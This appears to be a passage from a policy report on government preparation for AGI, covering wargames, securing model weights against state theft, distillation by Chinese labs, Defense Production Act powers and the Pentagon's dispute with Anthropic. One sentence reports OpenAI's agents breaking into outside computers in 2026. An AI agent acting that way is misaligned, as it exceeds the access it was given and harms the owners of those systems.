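The Federation drew on a workshop it held in the US Capitol on September 18, 2025, with about 80 people from government, research, industry and civil society. Participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and some warned against basing policy on any single date. But they broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthened the case for planning early, and looked for "no-regrets" steps that would be useful in many futures. The options included independent government testing, war games and a coordination center that would pool information without directing AI development, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

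Some people were skeptical of a Manhattan Project for AI because private companies in several countries do most of the research and much of it is open. They also thought competition between companies was driving the race more than any government strategy was. If so, the US government could slow the race somewhat by regulating American companies, even before reaching an agreement with China.

In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a similar event with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The centre's report on the full-day scenario exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

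The agreement at these workshops is only weak evidence that AGI is close or that the plans would work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, funded and helped organize the Washington event. People who spend a day discussing AGI are also more likely than most people to think it deserves attention. The workshops are more useful for the options they produced, which a skeptic can judge on their merits.

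### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put people under more pressure. Players form a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players receive news of an emergency, discuss options prepared by their staffs and recommend a response to the president.

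Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 of these two-hour exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they spent more than 1,400 hours on the exercises, which implies roughly 13 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario that tests how officials would respond to a race to AGI. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has passed what it regards as a test for AGI, and asks for direct government support.

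The players had to judge whether either claim was credible, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. Many favored investment, looser energy rules or giving the labs access to sensitive, even classified, government data. But they disagreed about what was at stake. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to risk instability between the United States and China. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

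All the players received the same news about timing and still disagreed. This fits the worked example, in which people with the same forecast can want opposite things because they see different downsides. Even a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive would therefore leave much of the argument unresolved.

Other scenarios produced more agreement about what the government lacks. In a robot insurgency scenario, players wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). The capabilities proposed after a biological weapons scenario included better disease surveillance, early warning systems and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the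 Viral Uplift Scenario*).

These exercises cannot show that the recommended responses would succeed, because they end before anyone has to carry them out. Players also know that the crisis isn't real, and they have two hours rather than two months. A harder test would be unannounced and use the actual officials and phone lists. It could reveal problems the government can fix, such as a drill message about a stolen model taking three days to reach the White House.

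### Whether planning distracts from present harms

Critics of AGI planning think it distracts from the damage AI already does. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* says faith in AGI often comes at the expense of real material needs and can replace political debate. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) asks researchers to pursue more specific goals. One of its co-authors, in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, urges policymakers to be doubly suspicious when industry champions policies centered on AGI.

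The critics are right that "AGI" is a vague term, and some AGI planners agree. That vagueness is partly why the Federation of American Scientists prefers specific capabilities as warning signs. The critics are also right to be suspicious of companies' motives. In RAND's exercise, a company that claimed to have reached AGI was asking for government help, and a real company would have the same reason to exaggerate.

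But doubt about AGI's arrival does not justify refusing to plan for it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, admit that the timelines are uncertain and argue that dismissing AGI would leave the country "intellectually bankrupt" if it came. That risk justifies modest preparations, which can take little staff time. If 50 officials each spent two days a quarter on drills, they would use 400 working days a year, about as much as two full-time employees.

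Many of these preparations would also reduce present harms. A hotline, monitoring of AI agents and incident-reporting rules would all have been useful when OpenAI's agents broke into outside computers in the summer of 2026, and people could support these measures without believing in AGI. In July, RAND warned that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, and that the value of AI will depend on how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm from these incidents.

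The objection is much stronger against expensive plans. A crash program that cost $200 billion would take money from other needs, and if AGI turned out to be decades away, much of the hardware would be obsolete before it mattered. Political attention is limited too. A legislature that devotes its only AI hearing of the month to superintelligence has none left for automated systems that wrongly cut off people's benefits. Emergency drills would not help those people, who need regulators with the time and authority to hear their complaints.

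## Whether labs can be secured against states without state help

A private lab probably cannot keep its models from a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing them a top priority. Aschenbrenner treats this as nearly enough on its own to require a government project. But the research behind the claim is about how much security help labs need, not who should decide what they train. Public evidence of thefts is also more limited than participants in the debate often suggest.

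### RAND's five security levels

The claim rests mostly on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed about 30 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unknown software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes and described the security a lab would need against each.

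| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centers, with weights kept only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, and two independent layers of defense |
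| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, and four independent layers |
| 5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers |

A lab needs several layers of security because a state may know a way through any one of them. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, two independent layers would stop the attack 75 percent of the time, and eight would stop it more than 99 percent of the time. Real layers are seldom fully independent, since one bribed administrator might open several.

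Limits on outgoing data slow theft because model weights are so large. If the hypothetical Larkfield's weights take up two terabytes and its hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to copy them over the network. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would achieve little and badly disrupt legitimate work.

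RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Level 5 calls for protection equal to what the government gives its most sensitive secrets, which few people outside government have experience with. Companies also know less than the government does about the attacks they face. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

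These were expert judgments, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Opinions ranged from thinking level 3 would stop everyone to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, government help won't be enough either. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies have themselves suffered severe breaches.

### How secure the labs are now

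Labs do not publish which of RAND's levels they have reached, but Anthropic's security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives some idea. It covers attacks by criminal gangs, corporate spies, Anthropic's employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods, but not a new attack that a state designs specifically for Anthropic, so it corresponds roughly to level 3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically, and METR's findings at the company this autumn suggest that such an acceleration may be happening.

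OpenAI employees have warned leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. For example, anyone who could access the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, thinks AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

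Some of the weaknesses are fairly ordinary, and a company can fix them without help from the state. In October, friendly hackers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' products, according to thezvi in *AI #192*. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, said labs sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

The labs have also begun to prepare for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements, with contributions from security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic. The nonprofit task force behind it wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The task force plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its design would keep the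 weights in enclosures inside a network with no outside connections, where only approved code could run.

Today's AI chips lack some of the protections this design needs, and chipmakers take years to add them, so a lab that waited for an emergency before starting would be too late. If Aschenbrenner is right about when an intelligence explosion will begin, even a lab that followed the task force's schedule might finish only just in time.

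### Whether China has stolen weights

Many people in the AI debate cite weak evidence for their belief that China already steals American model weights. After the November elections, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it "seems entirely possible that the Chinese government can and is stealing model weights", but he named no case. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* lists direct theft of American AI technology among China's methods, but "technology" could mean chip designs or source code as well as weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft and espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year, a figure that covers far more than AI.

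There is better evidence that hackers are trying. Google's threat intelligence team reported in September that hackers with various motives were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. RAND also mentions past leaks of model weights from Meta and the French company Mistral, but neither leak is evidence of a Chinese operation.

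The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring, because a good spy would leave few traces. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has stolen a frontier model's weights, and a 20 percent chance that such a theft would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 44 percent. Officials may also know more than they have disclosed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party received classified briefings for their November report on Chinese AI models, which has a classified annex.

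China could probably steal the weights of at least some American models if it made that a priority, but the public doesn't know whether it has stolen any. The possibility of theft is reason enough to improve security. Anyone who cites past thefts to justify something as drastic as a government takeover should have to show the evidence, at least to Congress.

### Theft of algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights and may be worth more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date could cut the computing power it needs to an eighth by stealing the latest ones. The theft would undo much of the effect of American export controls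 on chips.

These secrets exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Under the hardware limit, copying out Larkfield's weights would take 231 days, but copying out a five-kilobyte page of notes would take a twentieth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such secrets, and the experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could easily exploit human failings, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference. Companies can realistically reach the first three levels of protection today. The top two would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and companies might not be able to reach them without government help.

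In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. He had secretly been working with Chinese companies.

The allegation that an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder is still unproven. Prosecutors say he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives might meet Saudi ministers. According to The Indian Express, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the charges are true, the most serious known attempt to spy on OpenAI used a microphone concealed with toilet paper, and better protection of the weights would not have stopped it.

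### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from inside the lab. It asks the model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Companies often legitimately distill their own models, but American labs object when competitors use fake accounts to distill the labs' models, in breach of the labs' terms of use.

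Public accusations of this kind are much more detailed than those about weights. Anthropic says three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass for those of ordinary customers. OpenAI traced part of a campaign that began on July 1 to people associated with the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. OpenAI says the operators tricked its models into revealing hidden reasoning but did not break its encryption or get into a database.

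On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of systematically distilling American AI models since at least 2024. The agencies think Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's progress, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026). China may also be using the models' outputs for weapons. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the military had used the outputs of American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling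 U.S. frontier models* (2026).

Together these reports make a strong case that large-scale copying took place, but how much it helped is less clear. The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and the House committees say much of China's apparent progress rests on it. An Anthropic representative described the Chinese labs' gains as "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company cannot precisely quantify them. American labs also have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' success to cheating.

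Level 5 security would do little to prevent distillation, because a lab with perfectly protected weights would still be selling its model's answers, which competitors could use to train their own models. Guarding weights therefore offers only limited protection for a lead. The House committees report that by September, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could write complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

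### What a company can do and what only a state can add

The threats call for different kinds of help:

| Threat | What a lab can do alone | What only a state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyal or careless staff | Interview references, limit access and monitor sensitive work | Security clearances, and counterintelligence against foreign recruiters |
| Foreign hackers | Isolate networks and pay experts to attempt break-ins | Secret intelligence about attacks that a foreign state is planning |
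| Attacks on buildings | Hire guards and build shielded rooms | Defense against soldiers or missiles |
| Copying through answers | Close suspicious accounts, hide reasoning and warn other labs | Sanctions and criminal charges |

OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). These recruits know how spies work, but a former CIA officer can't look up the CIA's current reports. In April the White House announced a plan to share intelligence about distillation with American companies, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. The plan would require little of the government and give it no power over the labs.

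Vetting is the hardest task to divide between labs and the government. A company can call an applicant's former employers, but it has no way to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has been discussing her. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of checks, which they consider the closest a private company can come to government clearances. They leave open whether these checks would be enough against a top-priority state operation. If not, they suggest that labs get government help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law.

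### The costs to research

A lab can protect its weights without disrupting most researchers' work. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Larkfield could give 30 people direct access and let everyone else use the model through software that prevents copying. Protecting the methods is much more disruptive, because hundreds of researchers need to know them and often make progress by talking to one another.

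If strict isolation slowed Larkfield's research by 20 percent, it would cost Larkfield 2.4 months of progress over a year. If Larkfield were seven months ahead of China and a theft would erase the whole lead, isolation would be worth the delay only if it cut the chance of theft by more than 34 percentage points. It would probably do so if an attack was likely and the measures worked well, but not if the same secrets were already leaking through careless conversation.

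Larkfield would also fall 2.4 months behind any American competitor that skipped the measures, which is probably the best argument for making them compulsory for every frontier lab.

Security measures could fall hardest on foreign staff. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses warned of Chinese espionage, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Excluding people by nationality would miss American spies and careless Americans. It could also spread the secrets it was meant to protect, because a researcher who loses her job at Larkfield still remembers its methods. In the 1950s the United States stripped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his clearance on suspicion of communism and eventually let him leave for China, where he led the missile program. Vetting individuals takes longer than barring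 a nationality, but it would retain more talent and probably protect more secrets.

### Protection and direction

RAND's finding supports protecting the labs much more than it supports state direction of their research. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the necessary hardware, software, vetting and facilities, so that the government and industry could use them if they became strategically important. Such a program could protect several competing labs.

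The United States already does something similar for defense contractors. It clears their staff, sets rules for their secure rooms and warns them about foreign spies, but the companies still employ the engineers and run the laboratories. It also limits foreign influence over companies that hold classified information, which could be a problem for labs with Gulf investors. Larkfield could accept the same protection and keep more independence than most defense contractors, because it has many private customers.

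Even powers meant only to protect a lab can give officials some control over its research. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance. An official who could withdraw clearances at Larkfield could similarly remove a chief scientist who objected to a military project. A right of appeal to an independent panel would reduce this danger.

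The bigger conflict is with selling the models. Customers need to reach a model online, but level 5 depends on isolation, and RAND thinks labs need more research before they can combine the two. If the government required level 5 for Larkfield's newest model next year, it would in effect ban the model's sale. A narrower rule could require isolation only for unreleased models that do AI research, where a theft would probably matter most, and let Larkfield sell weaker models under lighter protection. Officials would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to connect to the internet, which would give them much of the power of a release veto.

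## Legal powers over a lab, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Under existing law, a president can require a lab to fill government orders first, demand information from it, cut off its foreign users and stop buying its products. It is much less clear that he can make a lab train a model it objects to, and he probably cannot take over the company on his own authority. In early 2026 the Defense Department threatened to compel Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models, then blacklisted the company when it refused. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

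### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the government could get war supplies from private companies. Three of its seven original titles are still in use.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the act's strongest powers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides them into two. The first lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before others. If the Defense Department placed a priority order with the hypothetical Larkfield, Larkfield would run the department's requests before other customers' requests, but the department would pay the usual price for the standard model. Agencies routinely place such orders, including for software.

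The second power goes much further. The president can make a company accept a contract, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. But presidents have seldom used it since the 1950s, and courts have hardly tested it. The act also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before he controls its general distribution to civilians. He could probably make that finding for advanced chips.

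Title III lets the government expand an industry it needs by buying goods, lending money and committing to purchases, rather than by issuing orders. In October 2026 the president used it to support oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest money went to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. If a gas pipeline qualifies, then surely the secure data centers that labs need to protect themselves from foreign spies could too.

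Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 order, which is no longer in force, used this power to require labs to report on their safety test results, training runs and model weights. Another president could restore those reports by signing a new order, and doing so would be the easiest way to reduce officials' uncertainty about the labs.

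The same title lets companies make voluntary agreements that help national defense. In June 2026 President Trump authorized the defense secretary to use this provision for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Companies that follow such an agreement gain a defense against antitrust suits. Rival labs that want to slow down together but fear antitrust law might therefore be able to do so under government supervision, if officials could show how a slowdown served national defense.

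The act appears to be in force in early December 2026. Its main powers were due to expire at the end of September, but the administration was still using them in October. Congress has set a deadline of December 11 for government funding and several other expiring laws, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If Congress extended the act only to that date, Titles I and III and the power to demand information could lapse within days. The provision on voluntary agreements has no expiry date.

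### Whether the act could compel a lab to train, alter or hand over a model

The answer depends on whether the government is asking for something the lab already sells. Some agencies believe they can make a company accept an order for a product it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that if Congress meant to grant this power, it should have said so clearly in the act, and it did not. The act's regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

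| Order to Larkfield | Legal footing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the government's requests first | Strong | It gets the existing product, only sooner |
| Supply the existing model without usage limits | Contested | The limits may be mere terms of sale or part of the product |
| Retrain a model to do what it now refuses | Weaker | A retrained model looks like a new product |
| Train a new model to the government's design | Weaker | Larkfield does not yet make it |
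| Hand over the weights | Weaker, unless Larkfield already delivers copies | Larkfield sells access, not the model itself |

The second row describes the demand the Pentagon probably had in mind for Anthropic. The government could argue that Claude without contractual limits is the same model with the same weights. Anthropic could answer that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government here, even though he later filed a court brief on Anthropic's side.

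To justify forcing a lab to retrain a model, the government would point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Courts might be skeptical because the major questions doctrine makes them doubt that Congress would grant sweeping powers in ambiguous language. The Supreme Court recently used that doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. In 2016, a federal magistrate judge in New York also refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the government was relying on a much vaguer law in that case. Anthropic in particular could not easily claim that it never builds models for the government, because it already makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies.

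An order to hand over weights would have been easier to defend in 1950, because the original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A lab that had already installed copies of its model on government networks would have less reason to claim that it does not supply weights.

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a lab to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days. Even if the government won, the lab's researchers could still resign.

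### Seizure, compensation and speech

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (the Steel Seizure case) that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him this power. Congress had already rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes. Truman could have tried the Defense Production Act's requisition title, but his lawyers considered its procedures too slow.

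A president who seized Larkfield by executive order would probably lose in court for the same reason. A section of the 1948 draft law still allows him to take over a plant that refuses a military order, but only for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, which hardly describes a model with millions of civilian users. The Steel Seizure case would not protect Larkfield if Congress voted to nationalize it. A court ruling might also come too late, since Truman held the mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and a president might not want control for longer than that in an intelligence explosion.

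The Fifth Amendment lets the government lawfully seize property but requires it to pay just compensation, normally the market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the rule probably covers model weights and algorithmic secrets. Buying all of Anthropic would cost about $1.3 trillion, which no president could spend without Congress. Taking a copy of the weights might cost far less, because courts usually base compensation on what the owner has lost, and the lab would still have its model and customers if the government kept the copy secret.

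A lab could make two First Amendment claims against the government. The first is that its training decisions are a form of expression, so an order to remove a model's refusals would force the company to express values it rejects. The law on this is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by social media companies about what to display are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far the principle goes. The second, more familiar claim is that officials retaliated against a company for criticizing them. Anthropic has won on that claim in one court.

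### Export controls and the suspension of Fable 5

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict who outside the United States can receive a technology and which foreign nationals inside the country can use it. They were the legal basis for the department's directive of June 12, 2026, which took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

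The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advises AI developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. If a developer can't do this, an order about foreigners can effectively block access to its models across the whole American market. Such an order could also lock a lab's foreign researchers out of their own model.

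Export controls may therefore be a president's fastest power over a released model. They are also hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted them from most of the law that judges ordinarily use to review agency decisions. But officials can't use them to control what a lab trains, and a lab can keep using a restricted model internally with its American staff.

### Secrecy law

Nuclear weapons secrecy rests on special laws. In 1946 Congress made nuclear fuel government property and made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. The secrecy rule applies to an AI model only to the extent that the model contains nuclear secrets.

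Officials can classify other information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. They could not classify Larkfield's training methods unless Larkfield had developed them under a government contract or otherwise placed them under government control. A 1951 law lets the government keep a patent application secret, but a lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Aschenbrenner's secure project would therefore need either contracts that the labs accepted or a new law.

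### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic was a trusted supplier until early 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

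That fall, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

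The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. But Hegseth objected to a company having any veto over the military, and told Amodei on February 24 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

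Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that defense contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. On March 4 the department formally notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk. By then the administration had apparently abandoned its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare.

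### The two lawsuits

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of the procurement code, part of a 2018 supply-chain law, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

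| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, but sped up the case |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Struck down the section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic |
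| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its views, given it no chance to respond and misused a law about saboteurs. The government relied heavily on a four-page memo about the risk of Anthropic's continuing access to its models. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access once the department deployed a model, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press.

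Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic and the Fifth by denying it due process. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk. She thought the government's conduct undermined its case, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and his department kept negotiating with the company afterward. Anthropic lost its broader separation-of-powers claim and its claims against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

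The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates its product, whatever the motive, when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On that reasoning, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to fail at tasks the military considered necessary.

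The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling because the two laws define risk differently, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts disagreed about retaliation, a claim the D.C. Circuit rejected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

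Katsas's reading would let the department call almost any AI supplier a risk, because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve gas. The fear behind the ruling is reasonable, because a military that builds its systems around Claude depends on whatever Anthropic puts into the next version. But the department could have addressed it by choosing another supplier or testing each version before using it.

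On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably by the full court, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

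For now, Anthropic remains barred from Defense Department systems. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but they can use it for everything else. The September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Withholding business and directing research

The department hurt Anthropic without getting what it wanted. On November 20, nearly nine months after the deadline, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, was still complaining on CNBC about Anthropic's terms. He said they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two limits in the court papers are much narrower. There is no sign that the dispute changed what Anthropic trains.

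The lost contract was fairly small, worth up to $100 million a year, while Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers together pay at least $1.19 billion a year. Anthropic estimates its total losses in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure.

Hegseth's ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic was a far greater danger to the lab. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the ban had forced companies like these to drop Anthropic, the lab might have lost the computing power it needs to train models. Lin held that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban. A government can thus lawfully stop buying from a lab, which a rich lab can survive, but it has much weaker legal grounds for forcing others to do the same.

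The government also found Claude hard to give up. The military used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Other agencies, reportedly including the National Security Agency, kept working with Anthropic. In August, Lin noted that the government was discussing using Mythos in a range of sensitive settings. Michael himself had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May.

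Pressure worked better on Anthropic's competitors. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified networks within days. With these alternatives, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without much harm to itself. If one lab were far ahead of the rest, excluding it would hurt the military more than the lab, and a president would have a stronger reason to compel the lab to cooperate.

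### A rehearsal or a contract quarrel

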